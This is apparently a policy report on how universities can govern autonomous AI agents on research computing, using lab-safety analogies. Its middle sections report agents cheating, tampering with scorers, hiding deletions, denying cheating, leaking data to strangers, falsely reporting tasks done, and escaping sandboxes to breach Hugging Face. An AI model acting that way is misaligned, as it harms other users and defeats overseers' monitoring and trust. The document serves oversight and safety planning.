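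Purdue adopted both documents in its March standard, which made them binding on its administrators while the companion was still interim guidance. NIST's High-Performance Computing Security Working Group announced the companion's final version on 4 May. A computing center can cite these documents to justify restricting agents, but its authority to enforce the restriction must come from the university.

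### Control of machines and accounts

The staff who run a cluster can stop a program on it without asking a committee, but they have no control over programs running elsewhere. Arizona's policy expressly lets them end an autonomous workflow immediately. They can also read the scheduler's records, so they are likely to notice trouble before the CIO or a vice president does.

Responsibility may also lie with a dean. Under the University of Louisville's *Server Computing Devices* policy, the dean of each school or the head of each administrative division is responsible for the servers in their area, including those that the central IT department does not manage. If a professor there buys a GPU server with grant money, her dean has to make sure that it meets the university's security standards. The Texas Administrative Code's *Institution Information Security Program* rule covers such machines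 directly, because it applies to resources that any department or employee owns, leases or has in their care.

A university can also regulate the use of its accounts instead of the machine an agent runs on. *Serious Security Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw AI* (2026), a notice from the University of Vaasa in Finland, prohibits using autonomous AI agents while logged in with university credentials. This gives the IT department some control over an agent on a student's own laptop, because the department can withdraw the login.

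### Powers of each office

The table below describes what these offices can typically do about an agent. A university's own policies may give an office more or less power.

| Office | Write a binding rule | Inspect | Stop a run tonight | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EHS office | For physical hazards | Laboratories and equipment | Only where policy grants the power, as Michigan's does for dangers to people or infrastructure | No; reports violations to others |
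| CISO | Security standards, often after wider review | Accounts, devices and logs | Yes, if the agent threatens security and policy allows it | No; refers the case |
| CIO | Yes, if the president or a policy has delegated the power | Use of university systems | Yes, if the delegation includes limiting access | Can withdraw access; personnel procedures decide the rest |
| Research computing center | Terms of use for its own clusters | Jobs and logs on those clusters | Yes, on those clusters | Can suspend cluster access |
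| Vice president for research | Research policies | Through compliance offices | By ordering the PI or computing center to act | Can withhold internal research funds |
| Department chair | Department rules | The department's laboratories | By ordering the PI to stop | Can start proceedings against faculty, with the dean or provost |
| PI | Laboratory rules | The laboratory's own work | Yes, by telling the student or asking the center to cancel her jobs | Can remove a student from the project |

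Suppose the student's agent starts overwriting another group's results on the cluster at two in the morning. The computing center can end the agent's jobs and block her account there. If the agent runs on her laptop, the center may not be able to stop the program, but the CISO can disable her university account and cut off the laptop's campus connection. The vice president for research outranks the engineers who do this work, but probably can't log in to the scheduler and may not hear about the problem for hours.

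The next day, the computing center can keep the student off its cluster, but it can't make her PI write a plan for future runs or supervise them better. Only someone with authority over the PI can require that.

### The Texas Tech explosion

The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* describes how chemical safety inspectors at the university reported violations for years, often without seeing anything change, before an explosion badly hurt a graduate student in 2010. The board investigates chemical accidents for the US government but cannot regulate or punish.

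The fifth-year student was working with a first-year student on a project to detect explosives. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) paid for the project through an agreement with Northeastern University, which subcontracted part of the research to Texas Tech. The two students were making an explosive nickel hydrazine perchlorate compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They needed more for their tests and worried that separate batches would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once.

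The two PIs had set a limit of 100 milligrams but had told only some students, and only by word of mouth. None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of it as a strict limit. The two students made a larger batch without consulting a PI, and no written rule of the laboratory, the department or the university required them to consult one.

On 7 January the older student noticed clumps in the product. He put about half of it in a mortar and added hexane, a solvent. Smaller amounts had not exploded on impact when wet, and the students assumed a larger amount would behave the same way. He broke up the clumps with a pestle, took off his goggles and walked away. He came back without them to stir the compound once more, and it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye.

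About three years earlier, the research groups had a warning when another student confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. A PI found out at a group meeting and immediately split the explosive into smaller quantities, but nobody reported the mistake outside the groups. The student who was later injured had watched this happen.

Safety staff regularly inspected the department's 118 laboratories and reported frequent violations to the PI and the department chair, but often nobody fixed them. The EHS office could not close a laboratory and saw itself as a "consultant". Some PIs thought that the inspectors were "building a case" against them and that PIs could not be expected to "babysit" their students. The chair was supposed to ensure safety but also ran a research program, which the board considered a potential conflict of interest.

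The EHS office was part of the university's facilities department and reported to the vice president for administration and finance. Professors answered to their chair, dean and provost, and the vice president for research controlled research policy and internal research funding. Nobody required or expected the EHS office to send its findings to the provost or the vice president for research, so the findings did not routinely reach the people who could have put pressure on a professor.

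OSHA's laboratory standard did not apply to Texas Tech, because federal OSHA did not cover employees of public universities in Texas and the state had not extended similar rules to them. The university had voluntarily written a Chemical Hygiene Plan, but the plan followed the federal standard's focus on exposure to toxic chemicals and did not require written procedures for explosives.

After the accident, Texas Tech made the director of its environmental health and safety office report directly to the vice president for research. It also extended the reviews of an existing biosafety and hazardous materials committee to cover explosives. All the universities in the program voluntarily stopped their work with explosives while independent experts examined their procedures. The stoppage lasted about four months at Texas Tech and up to ten months elsewhere. The experts recommended a limit of 500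 milligrams, and the Texas Tech principal investigators chose 50 milligrams for their own laboratories.

DHS also changed its terms. Its original agreement had required committees to approve some kinds of research in advance, such as work with animals, but had left the safety of researchers handling explosives to the universities. From 2011, every university in its research centers had to identify the hazards of its work, make sure faculty supervised students, and have outside experts review the safety procedures. Universities had to impose the same conditions on subcontractors. In the explosives program, a university that failed to correct its deficiencies could be ordered to stop work.

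### What a security office can learn from it

A modern security office with powers like those of Purdue's CISO can cut off a dangerous account immediately, whereas the Texas Tech inspectors could only write another report. But the office may have the same trouble the inspectors had in changing how a laboratory works. Suppose a security analyst finds that a professor's students run agents every night with the prompts off and no backups. No agent has caused damage yet, so the analyst has little reason to disable the students' accounts. She writes to the professor asking for changes, but the professor finds the request intrusive and ignores it.

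If the analyst's superiors are all on the administrative side of the university, she has nowhere useful to take the complaint. Kentucky's CIO would receive authority through the executive vice president for finance and administration, and Georgia Tech places its AI policy under Administration and Finance. These arrangements can work well for buying software and protecting payroll data, but they don't by themselves give a CIO much influence over a professor with a large grant.

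The Chemical Safety Board recommends more broadly that inspectors report directly to someone with the authority to put improvements into effect. A university's security office also protects student records and the university's bank accounts, so moving the whole office under the vice president for research would be odd. It could stay under the CIO and also send serious findings about research agents to the vice president, who would have to answer them by a fixed date. The vice president could then withhold internal research funds until the professor acted.

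Other universities divide these roles differently. At Michigan State University, the EHS office reports to the Office of Regulatory Affairs (*Environmental Health and Safety*, 2018). The PI is primarily responsible for safe research but needs a committee's approval before starting work with regulated materials. Purdue University issued its AI policy under both the CIO and the provost. A chemistry department would give more weight to a rule for agents with the provost's name on it than to one with only the CIO's.

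The vice president for research should not have a veto over emergency stops. A chair who also runs a laboratory has a reason to be lenient with other laboratories, and so, to a lesser degree, does a vice president who wants to increase the university's research income. The computing center and the CISO should therefore be able to stop a dangerous agent first and explain their decision afterwards.

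Texas Tech is only one case, and the board did not measure whether the new reporting line prevented later accidents. Several other things also went wrong there, including the missing written limit and the unreported near miss. Still, an inspector's report seems unlikely to help if nobody with authority over the laboratory has to read it.

### Universities in Finland

Helsinki spreads authority more widely than Kentucky would. Under the University of Helsinki's *Acceptable Use Policy*, every information system has a designated owner, who writes the instructions for its use and ensures that people follow the university's policy. The IT department maintains the systems that the whole university shares. If a department runs its own server, the head of the department or someone the head designates is responsible for it and can supplement the university's policy with instructions for that server.

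At the University of Helsinki, the dean can exempt AI researchers from the ban on OpenClaw. The dean is better placed than an IT manager to judge whether the research is worth the risk, and has a standing among professors that the Texas Tech inspectors lacked. But the dean would need technical advice to judge whether the proposed isolation works.

The University of Jyväskylä (2026) backed its AI policy with the rector's authority in May. Anyone who wants to install an AI tool on the university's servers needs an assessment first, and the unit can then decide for itself whether to buy a license. The digital director monitors the policy and judges when it needs updating, but has no express power to stop an experiment. Helsinki's acceptable use policy allows the university to deny access to people who break the rules, but does not name who would make that decision at night. Universities in both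 countries have been clearer about who writes the rules than about who can stop a run.

### A written delegation for agents

A president could settle most of these questions in a short document that names agents and the people responsible for them. The export controls section of Kentucky's draft is a useful model. The CIO and the vice president for research administer those controls jointly. The CIO has primary responsibility for protecting the technology and data, and the vice president for the compliance of research projects, so each can act on part of the subject without having authority over all of it.

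A delegation for agents might read as follows:

The chief information officer may set operating rules for AI agents that run code on university machines or through university accounts, after consulting the vice president for research. The chief information security officer and the director of research computing, or their deputies on duty, may immediately stop an agent that threatens other users, data or systems. The environmental health and safety (EHS) office may do so when an agent controls equipment. Whoever stops an agent must tell the principal investigator by the next working day. If the two disagree about restarting the agent, the vice president for research decides within three working days. If the remaining risk is high, the president decides.

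The last sentence is adapted from Texas's requirement that the head of the university approve decisions about high remaining risks. The deadlines protect researchers. Without them, an office that stopped an agent by mistake could leave the student waiting for weeks while nobody took responsibility for letting her continue.

The document should also cover agents that staff only suspect of causing harm. It could reasonably let staff pause an agent's jobs for a few hours while they try to reach the student, and allow permanent cancellation only when the danger is clear. Pausing can do harm, because some training programs can't resume where they left off, but it usually does less harm than deleting the wrong researcher's work.

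The deputies also need the technical access to use their authority. If only the CISO can disable an account, nobody at the university can stop the agent while the CISO is on a flight.

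## Whether an agent is a new kind of hazard or a faster user

A university president who signs a delegation of powers for agents, with named officers and deadlines, assumes that agents need their own. Lentner, at Purdue's computing center, would probably disagree, because he argues that an agent makes the same mistakes as a student, but sooner. If he is right, the powers that already cover students and their scripts are enough.

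An agent might differ from a human user in four ways. It works quickly, can do things its user did not intend, can follow instructions planted by strangers, and can attack other computers. Evidence on all four grew in 2026, although most of it came from companies and test laboratories, not university clusters.

### The Morris worm

Universities had to deal with a runaway program long before language models existed. On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1989) describes how the worm exploited flaws in common utility programs, spread to thousands of machines and disrupted work for many days.

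Cornell's provost appointed a commission to investigate the Morris worm. It found that Morris had acted alone and called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" (Meredith, 1989, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*). The commission considered the worm neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*). It also rejected the argument that Morris had done some good by making people more aware of security (Geymont, 1989, *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*). The federal courts were harsher, convicting Morris and ruling on appeal in 1991 that prosecutors did not have to prove he had meant to cause a loss.

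Cornell's verdict fits Purdue's view well. The commission could hold a student responsible for a program that spread out of his control, whether or not he wanted the damage. But Morris wrote the program himself and knew which flaws it would exploit, so it was fair to blame him for ignoring the consequences. The student with the bird model did not write the code her agent runs, and she probably couldn't find a security flaw if she tried. General rules have worked partly because very few users could do what Morris did.

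### Shortcuts the user did not ask for

Speed alone doesn't make an agent a new kind of hazard. A shell script can issue commands faster than any of the agents at Harvard, and universities manage scripts with quotas and job limits. But unlike a script, which does what its author wrote and can be read before it runs, an agent chooses its methods as it works.

Agents sometimes cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures how often. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using,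 and finished without reporting it. An agent on a research cluster would have many chances to make the same mistake.

The December 2026 results varied enormously:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
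| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

These figures are rough. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. The rates also apply to Gray Swan's scenarios, so they don't give the chance that a particular overnight run will go wrong.

Still, the results complicate some university rules. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and use, cheated in at least a sixth of runs. A center that favors models stored on its own machines, as Fred Hutch does, keeps its data in-house but steers researchers toward these models.

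Asking the agent in the morning whether it cheated may not help. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated and most would not admit it, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

Agents also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with six models and 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammates' work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

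Agents can copy bad habits, as students do, so a laboratory whose agents share a running log of experiments should delete a cheat from the log as well as reject the result.

### Instructions from strangers

A program that reads email or web pages can receive instructions from people its user has never met. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues from Northeastern, Harvard, MIT and other institutions tested this with six OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines. The agents ran on Claude Opus or Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and had email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted shell access. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

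The agents obeyed most requests from people who did not own them. One gave a researcher 124 email records, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine messages. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number but disclosed it, along with bank and medical details, when the request was worded differently.

Some failures involved no leak. A researcher asked an agent to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so with her approval it wiped its own mail setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still in the mailbox, and the agent's owner had to reinstall the software. In another test, two agents that had been told to answer each other exchanged messages for at least nine days. They used only about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, so the bill was small,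 but nothing in the setup would have ended the exchange. Agents also started background programs with no stopping point and reported the task complete.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often. They gave the agents far more freedom than a careful laboratory would. The agents refused several attempts at manipulation and rarely did anything substantial unless a person prompted them.

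People fall for deceptive emails too, so universities train their staff to recognize them. That training does not protect an agent's owner, because she never sees the message.

Choosing a model that rarely cheats does not ensure that it resists planted instructions. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on Gray Swan's test of planted instructions, although they cheated more often than most OpenAI and Anthropic models. A university that approved models on one score would misjudge them on the other.

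### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that each require an agent to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had designed the agents' sandboxes to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents got around both restrictions, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

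METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by staff of two AI safety organizations, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets.

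The agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, because they were trying to satisfy the test's automatic scorer. Most already had the right answer, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The hardest tasks caused most of the trouble. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The student's overnight run also has an automatic score, a target that may be out of reach, and no instruction about when to give up. Her agent is much less likely to attack anybody, because training a bird-recognition model has nothing to do with hacking. She could still add a line to her one-page plan to end the run after ten experiments without improvement.

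Speed seems to have mattered less than persistence. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, puts the campaign at about 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. That is fewer than three a minute for the whole group, slower than a single typical agent at Harvard, though investigators may not have recovered every action. But the agents kept working through the weekend. They found the login details that let them into Hugging Face on a Friday and had spread across several of its clusters by Sunday, a day before many university offices would have learned of it.

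Messages from other agents also changed what individual agents did. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack would be unauthorized and paused, then continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others read the board and declined to take part.

OpenAI missed a warning. One of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not know what it meant and let testing resume. Similarly, students and a professor at Texas Tech knew about the 30-gram batch, but the safety office didn't.

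### OpenAI's new rules

Much of OpenAI's response consisted of operating rules. The company began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. OpenAI had such monitors in July but did not run them on this test. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

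The company also paused some training of its upcoming models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. The company is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which may be its most useful change for universities. After the most severe alerts, the staff on call must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A computing center could copy this rule without any of OpenAI's technology, but it would need someone on call.

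Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests, Axios reports. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents attacked "real people and organizations" during evaluations by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI published an incident report and had tightened its test environment by October. Its case is closer to a university's than OpenAI's is, because AISI is a public research body that experiments with other people's models.

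### An attack on a hardened network

The Hugging Face attack used hundreds of agents and an unreleased model. By December, released models could do a great deal without either. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers had strengthened its security and left no deliberate way in. In April, a model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

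GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. No person helped the models during the runs.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest success took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. That would fit within the student's one-page plan, which allows ten hours and $50 in model fees. Limits on time and money can stop an agent from wasting resources, but the main protection against an intrusion has to be the limits on its network access.

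However, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the network had no security staff watching it. A setup error also gave the models a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a September evaluation by the security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of its "Hard" challenges and none of its "Elite" ones. AISI's newer result suggests that models can do more than this, but neither test shows what the public version of a model would do on a defended campus network.

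### How much of this applies to a campus

Someone who considers agents merely faster users can fairly object that all these tests were unusual. OpenAI ran its models with weakened refusals, and the model mainly responsible was a research model never intended for release. When OpenAI later repeated the conditions with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A researcher who uses a commercial agent as sold gets most of that protection.

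Universities have reported more ordinary problems on their own machines, such as computations run in the wrong place and careless deletion commands at Harvard, or copies of OpenClaw on laptops at Helsinki. Each of these problems resembles one that careless students cause.

Complaints from users in general show a similar pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. About 17% describe destructive actions and 7% unauthorized access. Almost four in five describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 121 (3.4%) describe severe harm. Nobody has verified these reports, and an AI model sorted them, so they are a poor measure of frequency. But they suggest that a computing center should expect many minor incidents, such as lost files, for each severe one.

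The objection is weaker for some laboratories than for others. A model that a laboratory downloads and runs itself doesn't come with the provider's outside checks, and such models are not far behind the leading commercial ones. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a leading commercial model from February on a set of 70 cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in capability. Computer security researchers also sometimes need to switch safeguards off to learn what a model can do without them. They would then be running something close to OpenAI's experiment, probably with fewer people on call.

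So Lentner's description seems about right for a commercial agent that works in one folder while its user watches. It fits much less well when nobody is watching and the agent has broad permissions and an open internet connection. Its user may then face consequences she couldn't have foreseen, from actions she couldn't have carried out herself. This favors rules that depend on what an agent can reach, as in the laser classes, over a single rule for everything called an agent.

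### What the agent builds

Operating rules cover how an agent runs but little of what it produces. Suppose the student finishes her work on birds and asks her agent to improve a coding model instead, using the same container, GPU and time limit. Her plan could meet every condition, and by the end of the year she might have a model that is better at running experiments than the agent that built it.

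If an agent's run produces a successor agent, the successor could have faults that no limit on the original run would catch. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, because the training rewarded it. A laboratory that trains an agent on an automatic score could accidentally teach it the same habits. The experiment might harm nothing on the cluster and cause trouble only after a colleague downloaded the resulting agent and gave it access to her files.

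It would help to extend the rules slightly, so that the laboratory could treat any newly trained agent as untested and start it in a sealed container with approval prompts on. But whether anyone should build or publish a more capable successor is a question about the purpose of research. An engineer who checks network permissions has no special competence to answer it, and a safe container is not evidence that the successor should be built or published.

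### A shared register of incidents

A shared register in which universities record both incidents and near misses would do most to settle whether agents are a new hazard, because one campus will not learn enough from its own records. If a serious accident happened once in 10,000 overnight runs, a university with 500 such runs a year would see one about every twenty years, while fifty universities of that size would together see two or three every year.

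Each incident report should give the model version, the agent's permissions, which safeguards were on, whether anybody was watching, what happened and what it cost to repair. Centers would also need to report how many runs had no incident, because ten deletions in a thousand runs would justify stricter rules than ten in a million. As with near misses in chemistry, researchers will report more if nobody uses the reports to punish them. Descriptions of a break-in can stay general until the center has fixed the weakness.

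The register should include accidents caused by people and ordinary scripts. If agents do about as much damage as people for the same amount of work, and of the same kind, Purdue's rules would be enough. The evidence would count against those rules if agents took actions that no user instruction explains, obeyed strangers, or harmed machines the user had never logged in to. A few confirmed cases like these should weigh more than hundreds of overloaded login nodes, which computing centers already know how to fix.

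A university computing center could also test Lentner's claim about ordinary errors within a few weeks. It could give the same tasks to students and to commercial agents on a copy of its cluster, with normal safeguards on, and compare how many mistakes each group makes. The test would reveal little about rare disasters.

Both projects depend on knowing whether an agent or a person typed each command, which Harvard's shared accounts did not show. Every participating center would need at least an audit log like USC's.

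## Which machines and accounts the rules reach

An audit log on the cluster contains nothing about an agent running on a server down the hall. The student with the bird model could run her overnight loop in at least five places. Even with the same model, script and photographs, each move would change which rules apply, who can see the agent and who can stop it. These are the typical arrangements:

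| Where the loop runs | Whose rule applies | Who can see the agent | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cluster | The computing center's, on top of university policy | The center's staff, through job records and logs | The center |
| Server the laboratory bought with grant money | University security policy, plus whatever the PI requires | The server's administrator; the security office, in part | The PI or administrator; the security office can cut off the network |
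| University-managed laptop | The IT department's | The IT department, in part | The student; the IT department |
| Cloud machine rented through the university | University policy and the provider's contract | The account's administrator and the provider | The administrator or the provider |
| The student's own computer and AI account | University policy, if its data, network or accounts are involved | The AI provider, but usually nobody at the university | The student; the provider can close her account |

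### Machines the university owns

The shared cluster offers the most supervision. Purdue RCAC routinely logs which applications people run and what their job scripts contain, so its staff could read in the morning what an agent submitted overnight. A cluster can also confine agents well. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a study of how AI agents analyze research data, ran Claude Code on a university's Slurm cluster. In the pilot, up to 12 agents worked in parallel, each in its own container with a private workspace and read-only access to the market data. The researchers logged every session's prompt, tool calls and cost.

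Cluster rules can also cover the account used to access the model. FASRC does not allow personal accounts or API keys for work on Harvard's clusters. An API key is a secret code that lets a program use a paid service, with the charges going to the key's owner. A student who connected her own Claude subscription would break this rule even if her agent caused no problems. The rule makes sense because Harvard's contract with a provider doesn't protect data sent through a personal account.

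A server bought with a professor's grant usually belongs to the university, not the professor. A Defense Department rule, eCFR's *Title to property acquired under awards*, generally gives ownership of property bought with a grant to the recipient, which is normally the institution. The University of Utah's *Vice President for Research (VPR) Statement on Research Security* (2024) applies the same principle to all equipment bought with research funds and requires the university's security tools on it. If a researcher refuses to install them, the case goes to the chief information security officer and then, if necessary, to the president.

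University-wide policies generally cover a laboratory's own server, but cluster rules often do not. The University of Oregon's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) applies to technology run by individual departments as well as to central systems. The University of Arizona prohibits autonomous workflows only on its "HPC systems", so a workflow that runs only on a laboratory's own server is probably allowed under that rule. The University of Louisville requires servers that handle sensitive information to be on a register kept by its security office, but this would not apply to a server that holds only public data, such as public bird photographs.

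Harvard University's *University Information Security Policy* (2026) makes anyone who controls a system that processes university data its "custodian", whose duties include monitoring and backups. A student who administers such a server for her laboratory is therefore responsible for monitoring the agent she runs on it, including overnight.

The security office may see some of what happens on the server. UC Davis' *Cybersecurity Mandate 2025* requires every university laptop, desktop and server on the network, including machines bought with grants, to run software that monitors for attacks. Williams (2025), the University of California's chief information officer, told faculty in a letter that the software logs metadata about files and programs and flags suspicious activity. It might flag an agent that was probing other machines on campus, but it would be much less likely to flag one that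 was overwriting its own laboratory's results.

The same software runs on managed laptops, where it also has difficulty telling the agent from its user. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, suggest that security software could block known agents from starting. But Wharton's staff acknowledge that agents are probably already using the school's systems "with no reliable means of detection".

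Closer monitoring would meet resistance. The University of California Academic Senate's *Assembly Resolution on Use of Trellix and Similar Monitoring Software* (2025), which passed in June by 27 votes to 6 with 14 abstentions, expressed strong concerns about surveillance of faculty computers. The university went ahead with the software. UC Davis tells staff that the software keeps its record of visited websites on the device, and that the security office will ask permission before investigating a serious attack there. These limits protect privacy, but they also make it unlikely that anyone will be watching the student's agent overnight.

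### Rented machines and personal accounts

Oregon's definition of university computing resources includes those "in the cloud or elsewhere", so the acceptable use policy still applies when a student rents a GPU from a cloud company through the university. But the computing center's staff cannot log in to that machine. Whoever administers the account and whoever pays the bill are best placed to notice trouble.

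A spending limit can stop an agent, but only crudely. Harvard Data Science Initiative's *Setting Up Anthropic API Access for Harvard Users* makes the PI responsible for all costs and calls monthly caps the "primary defense" against overruns. Once the student's agent reached the cap on model fees, it could no longer call its model, so the loop would stop. The rented GPU could keep running and adding charges until somebody shut it down. A cap also doesn't prevent mistakes that cost almost nothing, such as deleting a dataset.

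Some researchers may use a rented machine without realizing it. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of unapproved agents on work computers, GitHub's cloud coding agent edits files and runs tests in the cloud instead of on the user's machine. A student could start it from a university laptop, and the IT department would find no agent on that laptop.

If the student works at home with her own computer and subscription, the university loses most of its control. Oregon's policy covers personal devices while they are connected to the university's network, and off-site systems that connect to it remotely, so it would not cover a loop that trains on public photographs over home broadband. Harvard's policy applies to university data "regardless of location or device", and it defines that data to include non-confidential information created in connection with Harvard's activities, so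 the policy would probably cover her thesis results on her own laptop. But Harvard could not see the agent, and disabling her university account would not stop it.

A personal account opened with a university email address is still a personal account. Michigan State University's *Generative AI Platforms* warns that personal ChatGPT accounts, some of which people have opened with their university address, lack the university's data protections and compliance controls. At California State University, more than half of the surveyed faculty who use ChatGPT do so through a college-provided account, which suggests that many others do not.

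Bringing a laboratory's account under the university's contract can be fairly easy. Harvard FAS Research Computing's *FASRC Guidelines for OpenAI Key and Harvard Agreement* describes how a PI can open an OpenAI account, attach a credit card and ask the university to add the account to its agreement, which may take up to a week. But the PI is supposed to choose a login that the group can easily share, and to share the key too. The university would know which laboratory ran up a bill, but perhaps not which student's agent did. Oregon forbids people to share passwords or access tokens. Harvard's IT department recommends a central portal where each team member logs in separately, which seems much better for tracing an agent.

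### Purchasing and contract review

Before a university pays for an AI service, somebody has to approve the contract. At that point the university can refuse the purchase, or require the provider to keep logs, let administrators turn off features, and not train its models on the university's data. These controls apply to the account, so they work on a laptop in a café as well as on the cluster.

Michigan State University removed ordinary ChatGPT from the top tier of its approved software because of concerns about commercial terms, and anyone who wants it must now submit an IT readiness form every year. In the education version of ChatGPT that it licenses, the university turns off all third-party connectors by default. These link the chatbot to services such as Google Drive or Slack. Researchers who need one can apply with a justification, and IT staff decide case by case. Stanford University's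 *Available Connectors for AI Services* lists approved connectors, but Stanford disables several for the School of Medicine and allows no exceptions.

Before an agent handles sensitive data, Wharton's guidelines would require the school's security office to review the risks and the university's purchasing staff to review the contract, under guidance from the university's privacy office. Even an approved service could not use the most sensitive category of data, and it could not keep copies of some personal and student records.

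These reviews mostly concern where data go, so they would do little about the student's agent, which uses public photographs and is more likely to delete files than leak a secret. Turning off connectors wouldn't stop it either, because a coding agent with a shell can already read the files on its machine.

Purchasing review is even less effective when there is nothing to buy. The student could download an open-weight model, run it with the free program Ollama, and connect it to a free harness on the laboratory's server. The university would have no invoice or contract to review, and no provider could close the account. Wharton's guidelines explicitly exclude agents that stay on one machine and don't access multiple systems. *Leveraging GenAI Tools on FASRC Clusters* (Joshi and Weeks, 2026), a course from Harvard's cluster staff, teaches researchers to use Ollama. Purchasing review would miss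 these agents, even though open-weight models did poorly in Gray Swan's cheating tests.

A university can still write rules for free models. Fred Hutch bans all models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its cluster, including copies downloaded by researchers. Staff would have to enforce such a ban by checking what runs on the cluster, since they can't block a free model by declining to pay for it.

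The university can also set conditions when a lab buys a GPU server. It could require a named administrator, backups and a separate account for agents before the machine joins the network. Conditions on purchases would not cover donated equipment. At a workshop reported in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), Sriraam Natarajan of the University of Texas at Dallas said that most of his group's GPUs came from collaborations with industry.

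### Whether strict cluster rules move the work elsewhere

Critics of a ban like Arizona's can argue that it will lead people to run agents in places with less oversight. The available figures show only that this could happen, and there appears to be no published survey or usage data showing whether it has.

On the shared cluster that Zheng and colleagues measured, agents accounted for 19.5% of the observed users but 55.8% of submitted jobs. If the center banned unattended agents, some of those users would submit their jobs by hand, some would give up, and others would look for another machine. Many AI researchers have one close by. David Bau of Northeastern University told the same workshop that members of his laboratory try new methods on their own GPU workstations before moving to shared machines for larger experiments.

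Researchers also have reasons unrelated to agents for leaving the cluster. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their clusters three out of five or lower, and one reported waiting up to two or three days for a GPU. A desktop GPU popular with the respondents cost about $1,300.

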